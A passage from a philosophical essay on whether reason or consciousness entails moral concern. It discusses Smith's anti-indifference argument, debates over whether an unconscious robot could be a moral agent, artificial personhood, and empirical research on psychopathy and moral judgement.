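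The most ambitious recent argument that indifference is irrational comes from Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He used to think that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things, and he now considers his argument for this a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (barely disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon). They answer each other's arguments to their own satisfaction and still disagree about what is worth wanting. We can't tell which of them started from bad premises unless we already know what is worth wanting. His new argument avoids moral premises altogether:

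1. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite lives well off its host, and a good agent reliably does what it has reason to do.
2. If an agent's reasons depend only on its own desires, as Humeans think, even a well-informed agent with perfect self-control is at risk. It may later want things that conflict with what it wants now, and other agents may get in its way.
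3. Agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's doing so.
4. An ideal agent therefore has these desires, and we can rationally criticise one that lacks them.

The argument is weak at its last step. The indifferent creature is safer if its neighbours want to help it, but wanting to help them would contribute much less to its own success. Smith stipulates that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, yet the creature could hope for such neighbours without wanting to be one. His own example of a parasite illustrates the problem, since wishing its rivals well would not make it a better parasite. Smith doesn't claim to have shown that his picture of the ideal agent is the best one.

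The argument also wouldn't apply to most sentient beings, even if it worked. Smith says that infants, magpies and great white sharks have motives but no reasons in this sense, because they can't form the idea that someone might criticise them for what they do. An indifferent philosopher might therefore be making a mistake that an indifferent shark isn't, and she might see the mistake and remain indifferent. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues more generally that every "ought" has a rival standard resembling it, and that knowing what each requires doesn't settle which to follow.

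### What the view still has to explain

If concern is separate from understanding, it is puzzling that lacking it seems so much like a failure to understand. Atiq quotes Richard Boyd's remark that many philosophers have a strong intuition that someone unmoved by moral judgements has "some sort of cognitive deficit". In everyday cases, this intuition may arise because people who don't care about others usually don't pay attention to them either, so we mistake the two faults for one. But that doesn't explain why the intuition persists when we stipulate, as in the case of Julius King, that the indifferent person has noticed everything.

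Concern for strangers is harder to explain than concern for our children and companions, which sympathy and natural selection explain fairly well. Darwin believed that social instincts never extend to all the members of a species, yet he knew of men who had jumped into a torrent to save a drowning stranger. He attributed these rescues to the same instinct that led a little monkey at the zoo to defend its keeper from a baboon, but the monkey and the keeper were friends.

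Reason may play a larger part here than Hume's slogan suggests. Smith thinks we can criticise some basic desires for not being general enough, and that even a Humean can accept this. A creature with b = 0.5 for its neighbour and b = 0 for a stranger in the same state is open to that criticism, and might come to care about both. But a creature with b = 0 for everyone else treats all others alike, so we could accuse it of inconsistency only for singling itself out, and Nagel couldn't show that an egoist who does this contradicts himself.

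## Whether a being could be moral without being conscious

A creature that gives its hungry neighbour's welfare a weight of b = 0.5 leaves half its fruit for that neighbour. Engineers could in principle build the same weighting into a machine that felt nothing. If such a machine could be a moral agent, ethics could exist without experience as well as the reverse, and ethics could hardly be a product of consciousness.

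Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines joining a project to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that nothing in the idea of moral agency rules out success, though many philosophers would expect the project to fail.

Semler's claim goes further than saying that people often act without awareness. A driver who presses the brake without noticing is still a conscious person. Some philosophers treat corporations as moral agents, but corporations contain conscious people. Semler's robot has no conscious experience. It does have access consciousness, meaning that it can use what it knows in reasoning, memory and decisions, and she thinks every moral agent needs this.

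### What the robot would need

The robot must be able to act, which on the standard theory means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Semler argues that these states often don't feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

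Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, though, and their beliefs and desires may depend on that, just as an office that runs smoothly while its manager is away might not run if it had never had one. This worry is probably not serious for belief, because the main theories define belief by what it represents, the behaviour that goes with it or its causal role, without reference to feeling. Desire is less clear. Thea wants the marker only because she wants to share what she knows, and it is harder to be sure that a being with no feelings could want something for its own sake.

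The robot also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly, so anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Concepts like equality have no particular feel, and a person could know what sandpaper is without ever touching any.

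Pain is the hard case. Suppose the robot knows everything about pain except what it feels like. It knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the robot to know and meet its obligations, and she points out that we think about other people's pain in this third-person way too.

Moral concepts are of little use to a robot that does not respond to moral reasons. In another of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. To respond to the moral reason here, he has to notice that the bystander would be hurt, treat this as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his route because of it. A man who is bad at reading faces may know that pain counts against an act and still fail to notice that someone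 is in pain. The robot might instead detect pain from what people tell it or from their brain activity, and Semler thinks any source would do as long as the robot gets the information.

### Hills's six abilities

A being might do all this by following a moral rulebook, without understanding why the rules were right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose it was wrong of Dan to read his sister's diary, because she had written it for nobody but herself. Anna understands why it was wrong if she believes all this and can, in suitable circumstances:

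1. follow someone else's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out from the diary's being private that reading it was wrong;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as reading the messages on a colleague's phone;
5. find the right explanation, given only that Dan did wrong;
6. find the right explanation, given only that reading the colleague's messages was wrong.

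Karen Jones describes a man called Peter who is committed to opposing sexism but spots only blatant examples. He can sometimes follow an explanation of a subtler case, but he can't apply it to the next one. Peter could learn that a remark is sexist by taking a woman's word for it. Hills thinks this might give him knowledge but usually not understanding, because understanding involves abilities that take practice. She also thinks a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

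Semler argues that none of the six abilities requires feeling, since they are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new cases. Others find the list too narrow. Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience, and Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, criticizes the assumption that moral understanding always means understanding why something is right or wrong. Semler replies that Sliwa herself allows people to reach moral understanding in several ways, and that feeling is only one of them.

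Hills's work on testimony suggests a more specific difficulty for a robot that isn't conscious, which has to take our word that pain hurts because it can't learn this from its own case. Hills says that nobody minds taking a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but that there seems to be something odd about simply taking the friend's word that it is wrong to eat them. But if we tell the robot that people hate being burned and will give up a great deal to avoid it, we are telling it about psychology, and it can draw the moral conclusion for itself.

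But Kahane thinks that someone who felt pain for the first time would learn why it is bad. If he is right, the robot can repeat the explanation that pain is bad "because of how it feels", but it has to rely on us to know how pain feels. It would be like a critic who has never tasted wine telling us that one bottle is better than another because of its taste. This would limit the robot's understanding of why cruelty is wrong much more than its understanding of why Dan shouldn't have read his sister's diary, since she might never find out and be hurt.

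### Whether a little experience is necessary

Semler thinks first-hand experience matters less than we suppose. Someone who has sometimes been sad doesn't understand depression just because of that, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she said she did. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is a refugee. We also understand why it is wrong to hurt octopuses, although we can't imagine what their pain is like.

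Carissa Véliz, who thinks that moral agents have to be sentient, can accept all of this. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she says that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. In her view, some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough, but nobody can be a moral agent without it. Semler admits that her examples don't refute this, because everyone in them has felt something. A person who has never seen scarlet can guess at it from crimson, but not without having seen any colour at all.

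Semler replies that her opponents still have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt a little pain helps with morality in general. It is hard to see how stubbing a toe would help anyone understand what is wrong with breaking promises. Kahane's account of first pain at least partly answers the question of why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, but it covers only wrongs that involve suffering.

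Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that the concept of moral wrongness depends on emotion. As a neo-sentimentalist, he explains moral judgements in terms of when emotions such as guilt and anger are appropriate. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but she can't properly grasp the connection between a colour and feeling calm, because that connection depends on how the colour looks. Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of the meaning of "wrong".

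Semler answers that the blind woman surely has the concept of red, even if she misses something about it. She can also learn that blue calms people, and study the brain to find out why.

This reply is more convincing for colour than for wrongness. Suppose a robot learned to use the word "wrong" by studying what makes people angry. In Huckleberry Finn's town, it would learn that helping a runaway slave is wrong. Huck learned the same lesson, but his feeling for Jim stopped him from acting on it. The robot would have to correct the lesson by reasoning, perhaps by noticing that Jim wants his freedom for the same reasons as anyone else. That seems possible, and plenty of people with strong feelings never corrected the lesson. Rodogno's argument requires emotion to be indispensable, but Huck's case suggests at most that emotion can help.

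### Moral zombies

Véliz considers "moral zombies", creatures that behave exactly like human moral agents but feel nothing. They give to charity, betray their friends and apologise without sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms resemble them in some respects and that neither can be a moral agent.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which they do it. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, that is a reason why they were absent, but not a reason for which they stayed away. Similarly, the woman's request is a reason why the zombie moved, but Véliz questions whether the zombie moved for that reason.

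She holds that a moral agent must govern itself by its own values, and that only a being that feels can value anything. When we think about hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and may flinch at the thought. An algorithm's values could only be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and concludes that an agent can change course for a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason.

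Some of Véliz's examples show less than this. She notes that a killer robot can't become a pacifist, and that a program that helps colleges find poor people to sell useless degrees to can't resign in disgust. These are limitations of programs built for a single task. A moral zombie would resign whenever a human being would, so the examples don't show that the programs are limited because they lack feeling. She also warns that if we blame algorithms, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that a machine could never be responsible. Several parties can also share the blame for one harm.

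Semler thinks Véliz has mistaken the usual case for a necessary one. People generally feel the force of moral reasons, but they can follow an argument to a conclusion they feel nothing about, and we don't then say they have ignored the reasons. Feelings can also lead people astray. Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they are never frightened or frustrated.

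Semler also appeals to philosophical zombies, which function just as we do and so use moral concepts as we do. This adds little, because Véliz accepts that her zombies would behave like us and denies only that they would act for moral reasons. A materialist might add that such zombies are impossible. If so, the engineers might make their robot conscious without meaning to, although Semler could still say that its experiences weren't what made it a moral agent.

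### Whether anything would move it

Semler's case is weakest on motivation. She argues that the claim that moral action always needs feelings to motivate it conflicts with the common view that people don't act only for their own pleasure. But the object of a desire is different from how the desire feels. A mother who runs to her crying child wants the child to be safe, not her own pleasure, yet she may feel that desire intensely. Véliz can agree that people act for the sake of others and still say that only beings with feelings can do so.

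Semler also mentions the Kantian view that reason can move us by itself. But she concedes that without consciousness "some other capacity or factor" would have to provide the motivation. Her only suggestion is that the robot can have desires, including desires that others do well.

She adds that such a robot might have more desires about others than about itself. If welfare requires feeling, the robot has no welfare of its own, and the formula for the two creatures at the fruit bush shrinks to

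V = b × other's welfare.

With the same fruit and the same hungry animal, any b above zero, even 0.01, makes the robot leave half, because it loses nothing by doing so. If b = 0, both options are worth 0 and the robot has no preference. Without feelings, the robot has less to tempt it away from helping, but it still needs a b above zero, which the engineers supplied here.

Véliz would say that b is just one of the numbers on her list. Semler can answer that b does everything a desire does. The robot leaves the fruit whether or not it can see the animal, and if the bush were bare, it might look for food elsewhere. It would have no use for Atiq's anti-empathy pill, because it has no distress to remove. Hume's calm desires, which we hardly feel, also suggest that a desire can be effective without being intense. But hardly feeling a desire is not quite the same as not feeling it at all, and if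 the animal died, the robot would register a lower V without any sense of loss.

Whether this is caring depends partly on what we mean by the word. Frankfurt defined caring in terms of what a being wants, without mentioning feelings. David Shoemaker, whom Véliz quotes, thinks that a being unable to feel couldn't care, and that all its options would be "on an equal footing". But the robot's options are on an equal footing only if b = 0.

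Véliz also cites the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. She uses it to argue that a very clever machine might not care about us, but by the same thesis a machine could have the welfare of others as its final goal. So an unfeeling being could probably work reliably for the good of others, though it is much less clear that it would care about them as a friend does.

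### Rules and right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that weapons which choose their own targets could never exercise moral judgement. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out their argument in three steps:

1. A robot can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can do this.
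3. Therefore a robot can't exercise moral judgement.

Their second step relies on philosophers such as McDowell, who denied that virtue consists in applying rules. The first step assumes that a robot works from principles its programmers spelled out. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases. This objection has become stronger since 2015, because the leading AI systems are now neural networks that learn in roughly this way.

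The argument is not really about experience, because Purves and his colleagues leave open whether moral judgement depends on phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust our principles and intuitions to fit each other. Semler replies that any problem with rules comes from how we program machines, and that an unconscious being need not follow a rulebook.

In a second argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that a machine might choose as well as a human being. Even if a soldier picked the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine only 5 per cent, they think there would still be a serious objection to using the machine, because it wouldn't be acting for the right reasons. Large enough benefits could outweigh that objection. They compare the machine to a racist soldier who fights within the rules of war but kills out of hatred.

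Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers this argument unsound. The comparison with the racist soldier is strained, since he has vicious reasons and the machine, according to the argument's proponents, has none. They deny that a machine could have even something like a belief that a consideration counts for or against an act. But if Semler is right that beliefs need not involve any feeling, a robot could believe that the presence of civilians counts against firing, and hold its fire for that reason.

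### Checking an act against one's values

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go further than Semler and defend a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial system can be a moral agent without mental states. Neil Levy's position lies between theirs and Véliz's. Levy thinks people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance (Caruso 2015, *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*). But he means access consciousness, and regards the feel of experience as irrelevant.

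Suppose a manager sincerely believes in equal treatment but turns down a woman because he unconsciously associates men with competence. The association never becomes available to the rest of his mind, so he can't compare it with his belief in equality and reject it. Levy concludes that the manager isn't to blame for the discrimination. Some philosophers base responsibility on control over what we do, and others on whether an act expresses who we are. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy argues that both control and self-expression require the awareness the manager lacks, and that people are therefore responsible less often than we might think.

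As with the forgotten birthday, a critic can reply that the manager would have noticed the association if he had cared enough about equality. Arpaly's reading of Huck Finn is also a problem for Levy, because if Huck deserves praise without being aware of what makes his action right, a person can be responsible without the awareness Levy requires.

Levy's view would make the engineers' task easier, since their system would have to share information widely and check its plans but would not have to feel anything. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) supports him, pointing out that we excuse people because they were unaware of what they were doing, not because they felt nothing. For example, if a nurse gives the wrong drug because someone has switched the labels, we ask what she knew. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) argues against Levy on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds.

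The point about excuses is right, but it rests on comparisons between conscious people, so it doesn't show whether a being that had never felt anything could be responsible. Levy's explanation also assumes that an agent has values to check its acts against. Véliz denies that an unfeeling machine has any, so the engineers still need to answer her.

### Persons that feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, consider what we would owe a robot that was moral but not conscious. They draw on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that the full and equal members of a society are those who have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue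 that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that had both and felt nothing would be "not merely a patient but a person", with the same moral status as a human being.

They don't think current systems have these powers or that later ones will develop them spontaneously, though designers might soon be able to build them in. The powers also have to last. A system that ran for only a few minutes could conceivably feel something in that time, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

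Many people will object that what matters is whether the system can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we owe people much more than good feelings, and that human dignity comes from our ability to reason and choose how to live, not from anything we share with shrimp. This is a good reason to think sentience isn't all that matters about persons. But every person we have met can also suffer, so we can't infer from human dignity that the moral powers would matter as much in a being that felt nothing.

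Their political argument avoids this difficulty. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could accept regardless of their views about the mind, and requiring sentience would build one disputed view into that conception. Critics might agree that an artificial person should have political standing and still doubt that anything could be bad for it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider adding sentience to Rawls's conception of the person, abandoning that conception, or giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans. They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons but work out afresh what humans and such persons would owe each other. Artificial persons might differ from us, for example, in what they need to survive and why they cooperate.

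Philosophers traditionally assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, and strict sentientists hold that every moral patient is sentient. If unfeeling moral agents are possible, one of these views has to go, because the following claims can't all be true:

- There could be a moral agent that isn't sentient.
- Every possible moral agent is a moral patient.
- Every possible moral patient is sentient.

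Véliz rejects the possibility of unfeeling agents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept it and conclude that there could be patients that feel nothing. Semler leaves open the stranger possibility that the robot would be a moral agent without being a patient, the reverse of the newborn baby. We could blame the robot for dropping a child, but we wouldn't wrong it by taking it apart. Véliz adds that we couldn't really punish it either, since locking up a machine that feels nothing would only be for show.

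Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, finds it hard to limit moral status to sentient beings. Like Chalmers, he thinks the case of the Vulcans pushes us to accept that consciousness of any kind can matter morally. But trying to explain why may give us reasons to think that even consciousness isn't necessary. For example, if a Vulcan matters because it has projects, a robot with projects would seem to matter too, even if it isn't conscious.

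### Why the robot can't settle the matter

If Semler's engineers succeeded, we would know that consciousness isn't necessary for ethics, but not whether it is sufficient. To refute the threshold reading, we would need a being with a rich, reflective consciousness and no ethical orientation. An unfeeling robot can't be that counterexample because it isn't conscious.

The robot would, however, undermine one reason for believing the threshold reading. If moral understanding or concern could come only from experience, we might expect a being with richer experience to have more of it. But if the engineers could provide it through reasoning and built-in aims, a conscious being's ethics might also come from its reasoning and aims rather than from how rich its experience is.

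The engineers' failure wouldn't establish the threshold reading either. Véliz thinks the engineers would fail because moral agents have to be sentient, but she says that sentience isn't enough and that agents may also need emotions such as compassion and guilt. Her example is psychopaths, who feel pleasure and pain but in her view can't appreciate moral reasons.

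## What psychopathy shows

A psychopath can plan a fraud, remember his childhood, regret a bad investment and wonder what other people think of him. Nobody doubts that he is conscious, and he seems to be as self-aware as most adults. Yet doctors have described people like him as lacking moral concern since at least the 1830s, when the British physician James Prichard wrote of "moral insanity". If the description is right, psychopaths are the most likely real exceptions to the threshold reading, the view that a sufficiently rich and reflective consciousness necessarily brings ethical orientation.

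To tell whether psychopaths are exceptions, we need to know whether they understand what is wrong with hurting people, and whether they care. Bad behaviour alone wouldn't make them exceptions, since many people with ordinary consciences commit crimes.

### What the checklist measures

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness, shallow emotion and a lack of empathy and guilt. In prisons, researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. A common threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30 out of 40. Sinnott-Armstrong points out in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that the traits form a continuum and that fewer than one person in a hundred reaches that threshold. Studies of students and the general public mostly use questionnaires.

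Callousness and lack of remorse count towards the checklist score, so a high score can't be independent evidence that psychopaths are callous. Only four of the twenty items concern emotional deficits: shallow emotion, lack of remorse, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. A man who scored nothing on those four could in principle get 32 points from the other sixteen. That is unlikely, because the traits tend to go together, but two prisoners with the same total may differ a good deal in how much they care about anyone.

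### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas to school

The best-known test of whether psychopaths understand morality began as a test for children. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel asked children about hitting another child and about wearing pyjamas to school. The children said both were wrong, but most thought pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them, whereas hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said. They also thought hitting would be wrong in other schools and countries, and said this was because of the harm it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that most children respond this way by age four. Turiel concluded that children distinguish moral rules from conventions.

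In 1995 James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths treated the two kinds of wrong alike and referred less often to the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

Several philosophers relied heavily on evidence from these twenty men. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett argued that psychopathic offenders can't judge an act to be morally wrong and so aren't moral agents. Neil Levy argued in 2007 that there is reason to excuse a psychopath because, to him, stealing from someone is no worse than double-parking. Internalists about moral motivation welcomed the result because a psychopath who makes no real moral judgements can't be an example of someone who makes them but isn't moved by them.

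Levy described psychopaths as treating hitting like double-parking, but Blair's psychopaths made the opposite mistake. As Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to deny that any transgression would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. The usual explanation of their failure is that people without empathy don't see a victim's suffering as a reason that no authority can cancel. That explanation would lead us to expect them to be too lenient about hitting, rather than too strict about conventions such as those about pyjamas.

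Blair suggested that the prisoners wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. Those who agree with Levy could reply that a prisoner who grasped the difference would have known that condemning the wearing of pyjamas as firmly as violence would seem odd. That reply is reasonable, but it falls far short of showing that psychopaths have no moral concepts.

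In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, to make it harder for a prisoner to look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did, but some components of psychopathy did, as did unrelated factors such as IQ. The researchers concluded only that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their result deserves more weight than Blair's, because their sample was more than five times the size of his and their method dealt with his most obvious problem.

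Even if Blair had been right, it would still have been an open question whether psychopaths can be blamed for what they do. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols observe that we also blame and punish people for breaking conventional rules, and ask why that isn't enough to justify blaming psychopaths.

### Whether the test measures anything moral

Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, thinks that both studies relied on a distinction that doesn't mark a real difference between kinds of judgement. Some of his evidence comes from surveys in which adults don't answer as the children Turiel studied did. In one, about 10 per cent of respondents said it was acceptable for a captain in 2004 to whip a man who had neglected his duty, but more than half said it was acceptable 300 years ago. Whipping hurts as much in either period, so these people apparently thought the wrongness of a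 harmful act could depend on the customs of the time.

David Shoemaker had already raised a related doubt, that children who treat hitting differently from wearing pyjamas may only be responding to the fact that hitting is usually more serious. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional wrongs that children found equally serious, the children did not distinguish between them in the expected way.

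Sackris's main argument concerns the brain:

1. If people drew a meaningful distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, moral judgements would involve brain activity that differs from that of other judgements.
2. The evidence suggests that moral judgements come from the same general processes as other judgements.
3. So people don't draw a meaningful distinction.

He adds that if nobody has a separate moral faculty, nobody can have a fault in that faculty alone. A psychopath who can decide what to have for lunch should be able to decide that murder is wrong.

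The surveys are better evidence than this argument. People can draw a distinction that matters to them without having a part of the brain dedicated to it, as they presumably do when they tell a cousin from a colleague. A general ability can also fail in one area because it lacks the right information. A colour-blind art critic will misjudge some paintings, even though he has no defect in a special faculty for judging them. Similarly, a psychopath might reason as well as anyone and still go wrong about cruelty because other people's distress makes little impression on him. Sackris does show that a person's score on Turiel's task is a doubtful measure of their moral understanding.

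### How large the differences are

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis of results from two kinds of test other than Turiel's task. It covers 27 samples from 23 studies, with 4,376 people in all. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants decide whether to harm one person to save several, for instance by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. In tests of moral reasoning, which are based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, participants judge which considerations matter. A typical question is whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and appeals to self-interest score lower than appeals to human rights.

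Psychopathy had a correlation of .16 with atypical decisions in the dilemmas and .10 with less advanced reasoning, though the correlation with reasoning wasn't statistically significant. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation that psychopathy accounts for, which is about 2.6 per cent for decisions and 1 per cent for reasoning.

We can also ask how far two groups would overlap. Suppose we compare equally large groups of people with high and low psychopathy, whose scores on the moral task each follow a bell curve with the same spread. A correlation of r then corresponds to a gap between the two averages of

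d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations. The two curves share an area of 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Test | r | Shared variation | Gap (d) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in dilemmas | .16 | 2.6% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Moral reasoning | .10 | 1.0% | 0.20 | 92% |

If we picked one person at random from each group and guessed that the one with the more atypical decisions was the more psychopathic, we would be right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

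These numbers may even be too high. The average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But crude tests make real differences look smaller than they are, and all these tests used imaginary situations that hardly anyone will face.

A larger worry is that most of the samples were students or members of the public, few of whom can have been psychopaths in Hare's sense. If the relation is linear, this doesn't matter much. Someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would be expected to make decisions only 0.32 standard deviations from the average. But severe psychopaths might differ sharply from everyone else, and a correlation among students wouldn't reveal it. The meta-analysis found no difference between prisoners and other groups, but it had little power to detect one. Only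 two of its samples were offenders who responded to dilemmas. They included 80 men altogether, and the correlations were .02 and .33.

Marshall and colleagues also analysed questionnaires about which concerns people consider relevant to right and wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to almost all of them. The strongest correlation was with harm, at −.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. It wasn't reliably stronger than those for the other concerns, but it was larger than the correlations for decisions and reasoning. It also concerns how much harm matters to people more than how well they can think about it.

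### What a willingness to push the man means

The meta-analysis counted choosing to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of moral deficit. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer think this choice is often right, so a philosopher who had thought hard about the footbridge dilemma might score similarly to a psychopath.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, explain why very different people can give the same answer. Someone may push the man because she cares a great deal about the five people on the track, because she doesn't much mind killing, or because she prefers acting to doing nothing. The usual dilemmas can't distinguish these explanations, because the choice that saves more people also breaks a rule and requires action.

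Gawronski and Ng vary one dilemma in several ways. A hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it causes only stomach cramps. A director who cares about the greater good should be more willing to use the drug in the first version. One who would use it in both is not weighing lives, but an ordinary dilemma study would class her as a utilitarian. In other versions the director has to act to save the student, which shows whether people are following a rule against harm or just prefer not to act. Gawronski and Ng think psychopathic people probably choose sacrifice because they object less to causing harm, not because they are concerned for the many.

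The wording of the question also matters. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Emotional deficits in particular predicted the difference. The students were answering a questionnaire about hypothetical acts, but the result is what we would expect if psychopathy affects what people are prepared to do more than what they think is right.

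Combining different traits into one score can also hide their separate effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that the four components of Hare's checklist relate to moral decisions in contrasting ways. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of violent offenders that found something similar in moral reasoning. Offenders who were more manipulative, impulsive or antisocial appealed to advanced moral principles less often, but those with greater emotional deficits appealed to them *more* often. The study had only 29 participants, so the pattern may not be real.

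### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists often describe psychopaths as good at cognitive empathy, which is working out what others think and feel, and bad at affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. A con man, for example, has to know what his victim hopes for, but sharing the victim's disappointment would make it hard for him to keep deceiving people. Blair and colleagues reported in 1996 that psychopathic offenders did as well as other offenders at understanding simple stories about what someone believes. Studies of other antisocial groups have had mixed results.

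Brain scans give some support to the affective half of this picture. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders short films of hands touching, hurting or rejecting one another. While the offenders simply watched, they showed less activity than other men in brain regions that are also active when people feel such things themselves. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that at least some psychopaths can respond to others' feelings but don't unless they have a reason to.

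Recent reviews make this picture less certain. In 2020, Rasmus Larsen and colleagues reviewed behavioural studies of diagnosed psychopaths and, as Sackris reports, found no consistent, well-replicated evidence of deficits in empathy, remorse or moral judgement. In 2022, Philip Deming and colleagues found that most studies of the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, showed no relation between it and psychopathy. Small studies using different tests could easily miss a real deficit, and it would be strange if men whom interviewers rate as callous felt as much for others as anyone else does. But research has not clearly established that psychopaths fit the textbook description of people who read others perfectly and feel nothing for them.

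### Kennett and Aaltola on autism

Jeanette Kennett's "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002) compares psychopaths with autistic people to argue against Hume's view that moral concern depends on empathy. Psychopaths seem to support that view if they lack both empathy and moral concern. She took it that autistic people also have difficulty with empathy, particularly with imagining what others think and feel. Yet many of them are conscientious, hate unfairness and are upset to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't be what keeps psychopaths from being moral agents.

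Kennett's own explanation is closer to Kant. She thinks a moral agent must be able to be moved directly by the thought that something is a reason to act. An autistic man may have to reason explicitly to work out that a remark was hurtful, but he then treats the hurt as a reason not to repeat it. Psychopaths are often careless about reasons of every kind, including those that concern their own future. They abandon plans, take pointless risks and end up in prison for very little gain. On this account, their indifference to others is part of a more general failure to take reasons seriously.

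Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that Kennett had conflated two kinds of empathy. In Aaltola's view, autistic people may struggle with cognitive empathy but often have affective empathy, and another person's distress can upset them badly. Psychopaths have the opposite pattern. The comparison then supports the view that affective empathy is at the core of moral agency, since only the group that has it cares about others.

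Aaltola's distinction weakens Kennett's example. To show that moral agency doesn't need affective empathy, Kennett would need examples of people who lack it and are still moral. But Aaltola's conclusion goes beyond her evidence. The two groups differ in many other ways, and psychopaths' impulsiveness, which Kennett emphasises, could explain some of their conduct. The comparison also doesn't show that affective empathy is necessary, since a nurse who no longer feels anything at the sight of pain may still get up in the night to relieve it.

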